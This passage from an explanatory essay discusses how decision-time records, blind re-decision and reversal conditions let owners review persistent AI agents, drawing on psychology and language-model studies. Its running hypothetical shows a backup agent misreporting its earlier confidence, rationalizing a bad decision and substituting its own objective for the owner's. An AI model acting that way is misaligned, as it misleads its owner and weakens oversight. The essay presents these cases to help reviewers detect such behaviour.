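For a persistent agent, this is partly an argument for early records. An agent that wrote down its reason in March may still have it in June, but without a record it would have to compose one.

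But the experiment also shows that a model repeating a stored reason is little evidence that the reason is real. The models had never chosen option 8 because it was even. Shkolnikov wrote that explanation himself, and they repeated it as their own. A false reason in an agent's March record could be just as easy to retrieve as a true one.

Shkolnikov's single-author preprint covers two model families and a guessing game with one list of options. He registered the plan in advance and discloses two later corrections, which he says do not affect the main result. The argument about identical text is logical, so it does not depend on the number of models, but it applies most clearly to arbitrary choices. The backup agent had prices, folders and an instruction in its context, which might have led it to favour the same option in almost every run. Esakkiraja and colleagues detected early decisions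 in situations more like the backup agent's.

### A fixed reference does not have to be a true explanation

A decision-time record preserves what an agent wrote at a known time, so someone can compare it with a later account. It can serve this purpose even if the agent was wrong about why it acted. The record has to name what really produced the choice only if it is used to explain that choice.

Psychologists rely on the same distinction. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote essays against their own views and then changed their attitudes. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants said they had already held their new views. The researchers knew this was wrong because they had recorded the earlier attitudes, and they didn't need to know the reasons behind those attitudes. Holyoak and Simon could likewise detect the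 changes in their students' memories because they had kept the first ratings.

Suppose the backup agent made its March decision because a web page recommended dropping unopened folders, but recorded only the expected saving as its reason. That reason would be incomplete at best. The record would still contain the owner's 90-day condition, the forecast of 0.60 and a note that nobody had checked for active programs. Each of these can expose an error in the June account.

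The fields of the record therefore deserve different amounts of trust, depending on how far each relies on the agent's knowledge of itself.

| Field | Does it depend on self-knowledge? | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No, if the program copies it | Compare it with the owner's message |
| Evidence | No, if the program saves it | Read the saved copies and the log of tool calls |
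| Review date and reversal test | No | Run the test on that date |
| Forecast | Not for scoring it | Compare the probability with the outcome |
| Rejected options | Partly | Check the estimates, though not whether the agent seriously considered them |
| Doubts | Partly | Compare "I have not checked" with the log |
| Reasons for the choice | Yes | Change the facts behind the reason and see whether the choice changes |

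A reviewer can measure how good an agent's stated forecasts are, and detect any later change to them, even if the agent writes 0.60 without holding anything like a 60% belief. The Brier score depends only on the stated number and the outcome.

A decision-time record cannot correct a bias the agent already had when it wrote the record. If the agent had begun to favour dropping the backups before it estimated the risk, 0.60 may have been too optimistic. When the June account also gives 0.60, comparing the two will not reveal the error. To discover it, the owner would need the results of many such forecasts, or an estimate from someone who had not seen the agent's preferred option.

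To find out why the agent made a bad decision, she would also need more than a fixed reference. She should treat its stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. The program can restore the saved March context, reduce the expected saving from 22% to 10%, and run the decision many times. If the model still drops the backups just as often, the size of the saving probably did not determine its choice. If it stops dropping them once the program removes the web page, the page probably did. The test also requires the original model.

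## Can a record lock an agent into a bad decision?

The owner can use the March record to question the agent's decision, but the agent may read the same record as a reason to stand by it. The entry contains both the agent's choice and the arguments for it. If rereading them strengthens the agent's attachment to the choice, even an accurate record of a bad decision could make that decision harder to reverse.

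This objection concerns how an agent uses its record, not whether the record is accurate. Most of the evidence on attachment to past decisions comes from studies of people, while the experiments on language models are mainly relevant to possible remedies.

### Writing a judgment down

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) tested whether people stick to a judgment more firmly once they have written it down. They adapted an experiment by Solomon Asch in which students say which of three lines is as long as another line. Before answering, each student learned the answers of three other participants. On 24 of the 36 trials, the researchers had arranged for these answers to be unanimous and plainly wrong.

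Some students wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers. The table gives the average number of times students then repeated the group's error.

| What students wrote beforehand | Face to face with the group | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| An unsigned sheet that they later threw away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| A signed sheet that they handed in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

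Another group wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after every trial. These students gave in less often than those who wrote nothing, but more often than those who signed a sheet. A lasting record apparently commits people more than a temporary one. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets behaved as if someone would read them.

Like the signed sheet, a decision-time record is permanent and someone will read it. Commitment helped these students because the lines were easy to judge and the group was wrong. Commitment could also make someone keep a wrong answer after hearing the right one, but the experiment did not test that case.

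Bui tested agents with complaints about both sound and flawed work. Writing a record before reading a complaint helped the agents keep sound work and barely affected how often they fixed flawed work, so the test showed little sign of harmful stubbornness. But the agents also had a rule requiring them to check any specific fault, and they had not spent months acting on their decisions.

### Investing more after a failure

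People may become more attached to a decision after it goes wrong. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a manager investing a company's money. Some were responsible for the original investment and others were not, and the investment had either done well or failed. Students committed the most new money when they were responsible for an investment that had failed. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, and usually explain it by people's hope that further spending will prove their first decision right.

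The size of this effect is uncertain. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated Staw's study with a preregistered plan and found only partial support for the original result. However, *Vicarious Entrapment* cites several studies in which people escalated less when they were not responsible for the original decision. This is a reason to have someone else review a failing decision.

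Suppose the backup agent finds the 40 unprotected invoices. It could restore the folder backups, which would solve the problem but give up the saving. An agent that escalated its commitment to the March decision might instead write a script to copy the invoices every night, then another for the office scanner, and so on. Each addition would increase the cost of keeping that decision.

Whether people stick with a failing decision may also depend on what they expect to be judged on. Managers who answer only for results have a reason to keep spending, because only success can save their reputation. If they answer for how they reached the decision, they can admit that it failed without admitting that they were careless. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to reduce commitment to a losing course of action and found that holding people accountable for how they decided did reduce it.

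An agent has no career to protect, but its program can still give it the criteria for a review, an approach Nakayashiki used with some success. A decision-time record supplies the evidence and options that the review needs. The reviewer must still check whether the evidence supports the choice. Otherwise, an agent could defend a bad decision by pointing out that every field in the record is filled in.

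### Does attachment depend on remembering the choice?

Reading a record could cause the change of preference it is supposed to expose if people become attached only to choices they remember. But if they also become attached to choices they forget, hiding the record wouldn't help, because the preference would already have changed.

In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied 12 patients with amnesia and a comparison group of 12 adults of similar age. Each person ranked 15 art prints, chose between two pairs of them, and ranked all 15 again. The gap between the chosen and rejected pairs grew by 2.33 places among the patients and 1.98 in the comparison group, not a reliable difference. The researchers then tested whether people remembered which prints they had chosen. For prints they correctly recognized from the choice, the patients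 remembered correctly 44% of the time, no better than guessing, and the comparison group 91%.

Choosing seemed to change the patients' tastes, and the change seemed to outlast their memory of the choice. But the study came before Chen and Risen showed that this procedure can produce an apparent change even when nobody's preferences have changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, point out that this statistical artefact does not require memory, because it appears even when people choose only after both ratings. Lieberman and colleagues also had people rank a second set of prints twice without choosing between them, and those rankings stayed stable. This does not rule out the artefact, because the artefact comes from sorting items by the person's own choice.

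Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, measured and subtracted the artefact. Participants rated holiday destinations on an eight-point scale, chose between destinations they had rated similarly, and then rated them all again. During the second rating, one group saw a reminder beside each destination, such as "you chose it", and was told to ignore it. The other group saw no reminders.

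Choosing widened the gap in ratings between chosen and rejected destinations by 0.64 points in the group with reminders and 0.25 points in the group without. Without reminders, the effect appeared only for choices that people later remembered correctly. Another experiment, with 36 people, found the same link between the effect and memory.

Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, then tested 12 patients with memory loss from a degenerative brain disease. Their ratings moved apart after they chose, as the earlier patients' had. But for forgotten choices, the gap was no larger than when patients chose after both ratings. In both patients and healthy participants, only remembered choices showed a real effect.

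These patients correctly remembered 27% of their choices, when guessing would have given 25%, so many of the "remembered" choices may have been lucky guesses. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting a choice as remembered only if the patient also reported remembering it, and the result held. Memory might still not be the cause, because people may pay more attention to some choices, which could affect both their memory and their ratings. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* also found that people who misremembered their first choice were much more likely to reverse it later, but they may have forgotten it because they never cared much about it.

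The reminder experiment is stronger evidence about records, because the researchers decided who saw the earlier choice. The label more than doubled the effect, even though people had been told to ignore it. Some people may have adjusted their ratings only to look consistent with the label. Salti and colleagues leave open whether the new preferences last.

If the later studies are right, a program should hide the agent's earlier choice until the agent re-evaluates the options, but keep the record in storage for the reviewer. If Lieberman and colleagues were right, hiding the choice would help little, because the preference would already have changed. Showing the record would also do less harm, and a rating saved before the choice would be especially valuable as evidence of the earlier preference.

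A language model with fixed weights forgets more completely than any of these patients, because the March decision cannot influence it once the program removes every trace of that decision. Gemma was much more likely to change its answer when it could not see its first one. But a preference can survive in other notes. The June summary calls unused folders "the obvious place to cut", which would favour the old choice even if the program hid the March entry. The program must therefore also hide later summaries and any stored examples of the old action that the agent might copy.

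### Asking for a verdict halfway

Keeping a record means asking an agent to state judgments it might otherwise leave unstated. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stating a judgment changes the final decision. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 were given simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The models rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or both halfway through and at the end.

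The table gives the average final rating, along with the results of an earlier study in which people judged the same cases.

| Who judged, and which evidence came last | One rating | After an extra rating halfway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, innocence last | 3.54 | 4.24 |
| GPT-4o, guilt last | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2, innocence last | 4.79 | 4.75 |
| GPT-5.2, guilt last | 5.02 | 5.35 |
| People, innocence last | 4.54 | 4.00 |
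| People, guilt last | 5.38 | 5.77 |

An extra rating made GPT-4o's judgments harsher regardless of which evidence came last. It made GPT-5.2's judgments slightly harsher, but only when the evidence of guilt came last. In people, it strengthened the influence of the evidence they had read most recently.

These patterns don't look like stubbornness. When the evidence of innocence came first, the halfway rating was presumably low, so an agent that clung to it would have given a lower final rating. All the final ratings in that condition were higher. An early entry can therefore shift a decision without locking it in. The shift did not come from new information, because the evidence was the same either way. The study does not show which ratings were more accurate.

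The models gave only a number at the halfway point, and a full record with reasons might affect them differently. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was much less sensitive to the extra rating than the older GPT-4o. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for careful reasoning, did not reliably remove the biases in either model. A developer who adds a record-keeping step should therefore run the same tasks with and without it to see whether it changes the agent's decisions.

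### Can a model ignore what it knows?

A program could show an agent its March choice and tell it to decide again as if it had never seen that choice. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that instructions like this can increase bias. They tested whether two models, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, could ignore a person's race and gender. They did not test whether a model could ignore its own past choices.

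The researchers wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan. They asked each question with the person's race and gender included, and again with both removed. Because they could run the same model without this information, they knew what its blind answer really was. They measured the difference as follows:

- log odds = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")
- distance = |log odds with race and gender − log odds without them|

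The table shows the average distance from the blind answer. A distance of 1.34 means the odds differ by a factor of about 4, and a distance of 5.46 means a factor of more than 200.

| What the researchers told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
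| Use only this redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The first three instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but every instruction moved individual answers further from the blind ones. A model can therefore stop favouring a group on average and still not make the decision it would have made blind. Even a clean copy of the question did not help while the original remained in the context.

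The researchers then let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves that had never seen the information. When the copy had received a properly redacted question, both models mostly adopted its answer. Their final answers were closer to the blind answers than when they had no instruction, and the models no longer significantly favoured any group.

The models did this poorly on their own. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen consulted a copy in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Their redacted prompts often revealed the person's gender through a pronoun, and some left out the question the copy was supposed to answer.

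Models also sometimes rejected a blind answer after seeing it. In another test, they had to take sides in 60 disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 was shown the verdict of a copy that did not know which party was the user. It accepted that verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Christian and Mazor interpret this as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. GPT-4.1 could still see which party was the user, so the result might also reflect an influence that it failed to resist.

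For a persistent agent, these findings favour having the program hide the information. It should also send the blind answer directly to the owner or another reviewer, because an agent that can overrule the answer may do so selectively. Both models are old by current standards, but the method does not depend on a model's ability to ignore information, because a fresh copy cannot use what is not in its context or weights.

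### How blind re-decision would work

Blind re-decision means making a decision again from the original information, with the earlier choice and its outcome hidden. The backup agent's program could do this in June.

1. It retrieves the owner's message, the prices and the access log that it saved in March.
2. It removes the choice, the reasons, the forecast and everything written later.
3. It gives the remaining material to a fresh copy of the model, with the options in random order.
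4. It repeats the decision many times and counts the results.
5. It sends the count and the original record to a reviewer.

Repetition matters because a single new run might contradict the March decision by chance. With 100 runs, the share that drops the backups will usually be within about 10 percentage points of the model's true probability of dropping them.

The procedure has to change if the owner wants to know what to do now. The copy then needs current facts, including the 40 invoices, and the program hides only who chose the existing arrangement and why. Hiding the arrangement itself is harder, because the copy can see that the folders have no backups. The program could ask the copy which policy it would choose for a company starting from nothing, and then add the cost of switching. An agent can legitimately keep an imperfect system because of that cost, but not because it chose the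 system.

Blind re-decision also discards whatever the agent learned but failed to save, so a disagreement should prompt someone to investigate rather than automatically reverse the decision. Agreement doesn't prove the decision was right either, because a copy of the same model can repeat the same mistake, and if the agent gathered one-sided evidence, every copy will see that same evidence.

### When a newer model already knows the outcome

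Hiding the outcome from a model's context does not remove it from the model's weights. By the time of a review, the company may have switched to a newer model whose training data describes what happened after the decision. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, show how strong such knowledge can be. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, only a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall is:

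recall = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" for Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the company's shares soared after news of a government loan. Across many companies, recall fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended. A reviewer could ask a model a similar question before using it for a blind re-decision, and reject it if it can already recall the result.

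Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, measured whether such knowledge affects decisions. He gave 15 models economic data as it stood in particular months from 2005 onwards, and asked for forecasts. The models saw some of the data with its date and some with the date removed. Jia then compared months of crisis, such as late 2008, with calm years:

- gap = share of pessimistic forecasts in crisis months − share in calm years
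- effect of the date = gap with the date − gap without it

Adding the date significantly increased the gap in all six models from 2026 and in four of the five from 2025, which suggests that these models did not rely only on the economic data. In one version of Qwen3.6, the gap grew by 23.7 percentage points. When Jia put false dates on real data, many models' pessimism followed the false date. None of the three models from 2024 for which he could measure the effect showed it clearly.

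Removing dates is therefore a sensible precaution, but Jia warns that this "removes the trigger, not the knowledge". A model may still recognize the period from the figures. The safest reviewer is a model whose training data ends before the outcome, such as the one that made the original decision, if it is still available.

The published end date of a model's training data is only a rough guide to when its recall of outcomes fades. Jia estimated that point for each model and could compare seven estimates with the developer's published date. Five were three to eight months earlier, one matched, and one was a month later. Some developers publish no date. The study is a single-author preprint based mainly on American economic data, so the size of the effect may differ in other work.

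This problem is serious for an agent that trades shares or forecasts elections, but less so for the backup agent, because no newspaper reported whether a small company needed its old invoices. A newer model's training data could still include something relevant, for example that a widely used accounting program saves files in unexpected places. If that fact became public only in May, the review could fault the March agent for missing information that wasn't available to it.

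### Deciding in advance when to change course

Blind re-decision takes time and money, so an agent cannot repeat every decision every day. If it constantly reconsidered, it would also be vulnerable to any user who kept complaining. A reversal condition, written before the outcome is known, specifies what evidence should reopen a decision and lets the agent stick to that decision under pressure.

In Simonson and Staw's comparison of remedies, people committed less to a losing course of action if they had set a minimum target in advance and planned to change policy if they missed it. As with the registered outcomes of medical trials, the target helps only if someone checks the results against it. An agent attached to its decision might find reasons to discount a missed target, so the program should do the checking.

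The condition in the March record, that an excluded folder contains a file less than 90 days old, is suitable because a program can test it without relying on the agent's judgment. If the program had run this test every night, it could have restored the folder's backups and told the owner as soon as it found a recent file. A condition such as "reverse if the policy causes serious problems" would have left the agent to decide what was serious.

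Agents will not foresee every way a decision can fail, so a fixed review date is still necessary. At that review, the program should run the blind re-decision before opening the March record. If most of the fresh copies choose cheaper storage, the owner can read why the agent rejected it and decide whether those reasons still hold.

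## When is an agent right to endorse a past decision?

A review can end with the agent endorsing its past decision. The backup agent may have learned something since March that supports its policy, or the owner may have changed the objective. A reviewer who treated every favourable account as rationalization would make the agent give up good decisions along with bad ones.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about when people are entitled to approve of their past choices. Nobody appears to have tested their arguments on AI agents, but they are relevant to one part of the case for decision-time records, namely what a reviewer should count as an error when a later account of a decision differs from the earlier one.

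An agent can endorse a past decision by claiming that it was a good one given what the agent knew at the time, or by claiming that it should still stand now. A fact discovered after the decision can support the second claim without supporting the first.

### When a hindsight shift is rational

Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that hindsight bias is often rational, though most psychologists treat it as a mistake. People can learn something from an outcome about the evidence that existed beforehand, according to Hedden.

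Suppose jurors have to decide how predictable a train derailment was. They have read a summary of the evidence, but an employee who had worked on the line for years had seen much more. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment gives the jurors some reason to think the employee had seen signs of danger.

The outcome can also show how strongly the facts known beforehand supported that outcome. Hedden imagines someone who has all the data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is right. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If the person does get it, the first version is almost certainly right, so the data had pointed strongly to cancer all along.

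In *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, Dorst extends the argument to people's estimates of their own earlier opinions. He asks readers to guess how likely his brother thinks it is that Dorst likes broccoli. Someone who guessed 60% should raise that estimate after learning that Dorst does like it, because his brother probably knew. Dorst argues that people should treat their own earlier opinions the same way if they are unsure exactly what those opinions were and trust their judgment enough to think they were probably more confident of things that turned out to be true.

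Suppose an agent has lost its forecast for an event and thinks the forecast was equally likely to have been 0.3 or 0.7. Its forecasts are reliable, so events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time. The agent then learns that the event happened.

| Possible earlier forecast | Chance before the outcome is known | Chance of this forecast and the event together | Chance once the event has happened |
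|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7 |

The agent's best estimate of its earlier forecast changes as follows:

- Before it learns the outcome: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50
- After it learns that the event happened: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58

If the event had not happened, the estimate would have fallen to 0.42. The agent is not flattering itself in either case, because a forecast of 0.7 fits an event that happened better than a forecast of 0.3 does.

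Dorst proves that the estimate should rise whenever the earlier probability and the truth are positively correlated. For reliable forecasts like these, the size of the rise has a simple formula:

shift = variance of the possible earlier forecasts ÷ their average

The variance measures how far apart the possible forecasts are. Here it is 0.04, and 0.04 ÷ 0.50 = 0.08.

### What a reliable record changes

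If the agent can read that its forecast was 0.60, only one earlier forecast is possible, so the variance and the justified shift are both zero. Even a rough record removes most of the justified shift. An agent that knows its forecast was either 0.55 or 0.65, with equal probability, should raise its estimate of that forecast by only about 0.004. Dorst accepts this limit, saying that people who are certain of their earlier judgment should not show hindsight bias.

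In June the backup agent wrote that it had been about 85% sure nobody would need the files. With an average of 0.60, the formula justifies an estimate that high only if the agent was extremely unsure of its old forecast, for example if it thought 0.21 and 0.99 were equally likely. An agent that has lost its notes might be that unsure. Once the program opens the March entry, the agent has no reason to keep the higher figure.

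Dorst argues in part that people can't be certain a number captures their opinion exactly, even when they have just given it. So even with a record, an agent could claim that it was more confident in March than the 0.60 it wrote. A reviewer can't rule this out, but can still score the written number.

The agent may also be right to reassess the evidence. It could write in June, "I gave 0.60. The access log was probably better evidence than I thought, so 0.70 would have been reasonable." This is Hedden's second kind of inference, and it is legitimate even for someone who has kept every document. But the agent would be wrong to replace 0.60 with 0.70 in its account of what it had forecast.

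### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a perfect reasoner would already know how strongly the evidence supported each outcome, so the result could not teach them anything about that. Hedden answers that imperfect reasoners are still right to allow for their mistakes. He also doubts that perfect reasoners would be certain of how strong the support was, and borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Someone produces a correct proof, then hears that their coffee contained a drug that causes unnoticeable errors in 99% of people. Even if the drug had no effect on them, they should not be sure of the proof.

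More seriously, the shift should be right on average, but in experiments it often isn't. Suppose someone makes 200 reliable forecasts, half of 0.3 and half of 0.7. About 100 of the events happen, 30 from the first group and 70 from the second, so the average forecast for those events was 0.58. If the forecaster has forgotten the individual numbers and answers 0.58 for each of them, the errors cancel out. In the study of President Nixon's trips, by contrast, most students' errors leaned towards what they believed had happened. Rational uncertainty about a forgotten number should not cause this in people who trust their forecasts to the right degree.

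Dorst allows that people may trust their earlier judgment too much, and Hedden allows that they may shift too far. Hedden also excludes shifts motivated by a wish to protect self-esteem. So the argument shows that some shift can be rational. That is a reason not to accuse an agent of bad faith over a misremembered forecast, but it doesn't justify relying on the agent's memory when a record exists.

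Hedden also concludes that if outcomes are evidence about what was reasonable beforehand, hiding them from jurors may make verdicts less accurate. Blind re-decision, in which a fresh copy of the model decides without knowing what happened, could be less accurate for the same reason. A reviewer can keep the evidence from the outcome by getting the blind answer first and considering it separately.

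### "I'll be glad I did it"

An agent may also endorse a decision because it is satisfied with how things are now. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines how people commonly predict that they will be glad they made a choice and conclude that they should make it. This often works, as when Harman stayed in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she knew she would be glad of it the next day.

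The same reasoning can support a bad choice. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby knows that she would love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait until she is older.

Harman rejects the obvious reply that the girl's later gladness would be a mistake. As a mother, she can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world in which her child exists, because she loves the child. When she is deciding, however, there is no child to love, so her later preference gives her no reason to conceive now.

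Harman argues against the principle that people should already prefer whatever they can foresee reasonably preferring later, provided they will then be no less informed and no worse at judging value. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible. The aim of belief is always truth, so a future self who knows at least as much is like an expert. But what people can reasonably prefer changes with whom they love and what they have become.

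The girl would probably be glad whichever she chose, because if she waited she would love a child born later. Harman agrees that this exposes a problem, since the same reasoning then supports both choices. But she does not think it fully explains the problem, because someone could conclude that both choices are reasonable, and she thinks having the baby at fourteen is not.

Comparing how glad the person would be after each choice does not help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and whose whole family would be worse off with a fifth child. She would be more intensely glad to have had the child than not to have had it, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

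In Harman's other main example, parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Unlike the case of the young mother, this example depends on her view that deafness leaves a child worse off, which she acknowledges is controversial.

Another of her examples is closer to the backup agent. Someone considers joining the army reserves, which would make them tougher and more respectful of authority. They don't value these traits now, but they would after joining, so they would be glad they had joined. They would be judging the choice by standards it had given them. Similarly, if the March decision led to the note "keep storage lean", and the agent then judges the decision by that note, the decision will look good whether or not it served the owner. Unlike the reservist, who may be entitled to new values, the agent can get a new objective only from its owner.

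Satisfaction is evidence for a decision only if the agent would be less satisfied with a bad one:

strength of the evidence = chance of satisfaction after a good decision ÷ chance of satisfaction after a bad one

Suppose the agent approves of 95% of its good decisions and 90% of its bad ones. The strength of its approval as evidence is 95/90, or about 1.06, so approval raises the probability that a decision was good from 50% to 51%. If the agent approved of 20% of its bad decisions instead, the probability would rise to 83%. These rates are invented, but a developer could measure real ones using decisions of known quality, much as Khullar and colleagues did with software patches.

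Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. People are usually glad they made a choice because it turned out better, and their gladness is then a sign that they chose well. It is no longer a good sign when it rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment or an inability to identify with the person they would otherwise have become. The backup agent's three months without complaints could be misleading evidence.

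### Can rationalization be useful?

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) takes a more favourable view of rationalization, which he defines as inventing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People often then adopt these beliefs and desires, and Cushman thinks they can learn something by doing so.

Cushman starts from the fact that much behaviour comes from instinct, habit and social norms rather than reasoning. Because evolution, experience and culture have shaped these, they usually guide people well. An infant may pull back from a high edge by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then concludes that it moved because heights are dangerous, its explanation is false, but its new belief about heights is true and useful. Cushman calls such an explanation a "useful fiction". A tennis player who runs to the net after every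 serve out of habit might likewise work out what advantage this brings and start to plan for it.

To be useful, the invented explanation has to be a sensible one. Cushman compares the process to a standard rule of probability:

P(beliefs and desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A good explanation would have made the action likely and was plausible to begin with. Someone who recoils from a snake could explain the reaction by supposing either that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Both would account for recoiling, but only the first is plausible.

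Training may also give a language model useful habits that it cannot explain. Suppose an agent always lists a folder's contents before deleting it, although nothing in its notes requires this. It might later infer that folders can contain recent files that somebody needs, and add a rule to protect such files. A reviewer who accepted only reasons written before the decision would reject this rule even though it is a good one.

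Cushman's argument works only if the action contains information that the person's reasoning lacked. If someone wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen and walks into the living room by mistake, concluding that they never wanted cookies would be a second error. Cushman predicts that people will learn nothing from an action they can easily dismiss as a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. It is hard for an agent to recognize which of its actions were mistakes, and its own favourable account of them is a poor guide.

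### What Cushman's critics say

Several commentaries published with Cushman's article dispute how common or how useful rationalization is. Dahl and Waltzer argue that it is rare. They point out that in the experiment on imaginary holiday choices, the average rating of a destination rose by only 0.08 points on a six-point scale when people believed they had chosen it.

They also reject one of Cushman's examples, in which pregnant women in Fiji avoid toxic seafood because of a taboo, without knowing the danger. Interviews in the original study found that most of the women believed the food could harm their babies, so they already had a reason to avoid it and didn't need to invent one. Stafford's separate commentary, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, also questions the strength of the evidence.

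Berthelette and Kalbach doubt that explaining a habit teaches people much. If a habit works, people usually already have the belief and desire behind it. If it misfires, as when a parent switches on the light in a sleeping baby's room, they normally just admit the mistake.

Altay and Mercier think that rationalization serves mainly to protect people's reputations. They cite evidence that people rationalize less when their actions are private, and that having to justify a decision can lead people to decide worse. In one study they describe, having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong choose a compromise option more often and people in the United States choose it less often, so both groups moved towards what their own culture would approve of. An agent that writes explanations for its owner might learn to give reasons its owner will accept, though the studies they cite tested only people.

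D'Cruz distinguishes rationalization that extracts information from instincts and habits from rationalization that starts with wishful thinking. In the second kind, a man who hides his credit card debt from his wife may tell himself that the truth would upset her too much. He learns nothing useful from this, and it may end his marriage. Whether rationalization helps on average depends on how often each kind occurs, and Cushman assumes those frequencies without measuring them.

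Ellis and Schwitzgebel add that people often rationalize before they act. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that he is a fool and that he sold her a damp newspaper last week, so she keeps the money. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

### Three questions for the reviewer

These arguments suggest three questions for a reviewer who finds an agent endorsing its past decision:

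1. Would the reason support the decision for someone who had not made it?
2. Was the reason available at the time?
3. If the objective has changed, who changed it?

The first comes from the case of Dana and also addresses Harman's worry about attachment. The reviewer can give the reason to a fresh copy of the model without revealing who made the decision. For an important decision, the reviewer should also ask a person or a different model.

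The answer to the second question determines which claim the reason can support. A reason that was available in March can support the claim that the agent decided well. If it appeared later, it can justify only keeping the policy, though Hedden also allows modest inferences from it about the earlier evidence. The March record and the saved evidence usually show whether the reason was available then.

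The log of objectives answers the third question, and only a change that the owner made counts.

### Two versions of the backup example

In the first version, the agent runs a check on 20 May and finds that no program has saved anything in the excluded folders for over 90 days. The price of cheaper storage has also doubled. In June it writes: "We should keep the policy. I had not checked for active programs in March, but I have now, and there are none. The alternative has also become more expensive."

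In the second version, the agent never makes the check, and the accounting program has saved 40 invoices in an excluded folder. In June the agent writes: "Dropping unused folders was the obvious choice. I was confident that nobody would need them, and nobody has complained. The aim was to keep storage lean."

| Question | First version: learning | Second version: rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Would the reason persuade someone who had not made the decision? | Yes. Anyone can repeat the check and look up the price. | No. A lack of complaints does not show that recent files are safe. |
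| Was it available at the time? | No, and the agent admits this. It supports keeping the policy now. | No. The complaints could only have come later, and the claim of confidence conflicts with the recorded 0.60. |
| Who changed the objective? | Nobody. The 90-day condition still applies. | The agent's summary. The owner sent no such instruction. |

Both accounts rely on something that happened afterwards to approve of the March decision. The first agent is entitled to keep its policy, but not to claim that it was careful in March. It should also repeat the check, since a program could start using one of the folders later.

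The second account fails all three questions, but this does not prove the agent was trying to excuse itself, since compaction may have removed the condition. The reviewer can use the questions to determine whether an endorsement is justified, and can correct an unjustified one without knowing its cause.

### Cases without a clear answer

Suppose the agent says in June that the excluded folders contained only duplicates of files stored elsewhere. A check shows that this was true in March, but the March entry doesn't mention it. The reason would persuade an outsider, and the agent could have found it at the time. But nobody can tell whether the agent knew about the duplicates in March and didn't record them, or discovered them later while looking for a defence. The reviewer can conclude that the decision was safe, but not that the agent had a good reason for making it.

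A new assessment of old evidence is also hard to judge. The agent may write that the access log justified more confidence than the agent had in March. The outcome gives this claim some support, as Hedden argues, but one spring without incident cannot show how much. The reviewer would need to see how often similar logs had led to good decisions.

An owner's approval can be ambiguous too. Suppose the owner reads the June summary, with its aim of keeping storage lean, and replies "Looks good". She may have meant to drop the 90-day condition, or she may not have noticed that it was missing. The program should ask her and show her the original wording.

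Even an explicit change of instruction may not be enough. If the agent tells the owner that nobody needs the old backups, she may agree in writing to give up the 90-day condition. The log will then record her authorization, but she gave it because of the agent's own favourable account. The agent can follow the new instruction only until it finds the invoices. It should then tell her about them and ask whether she still wants the change.
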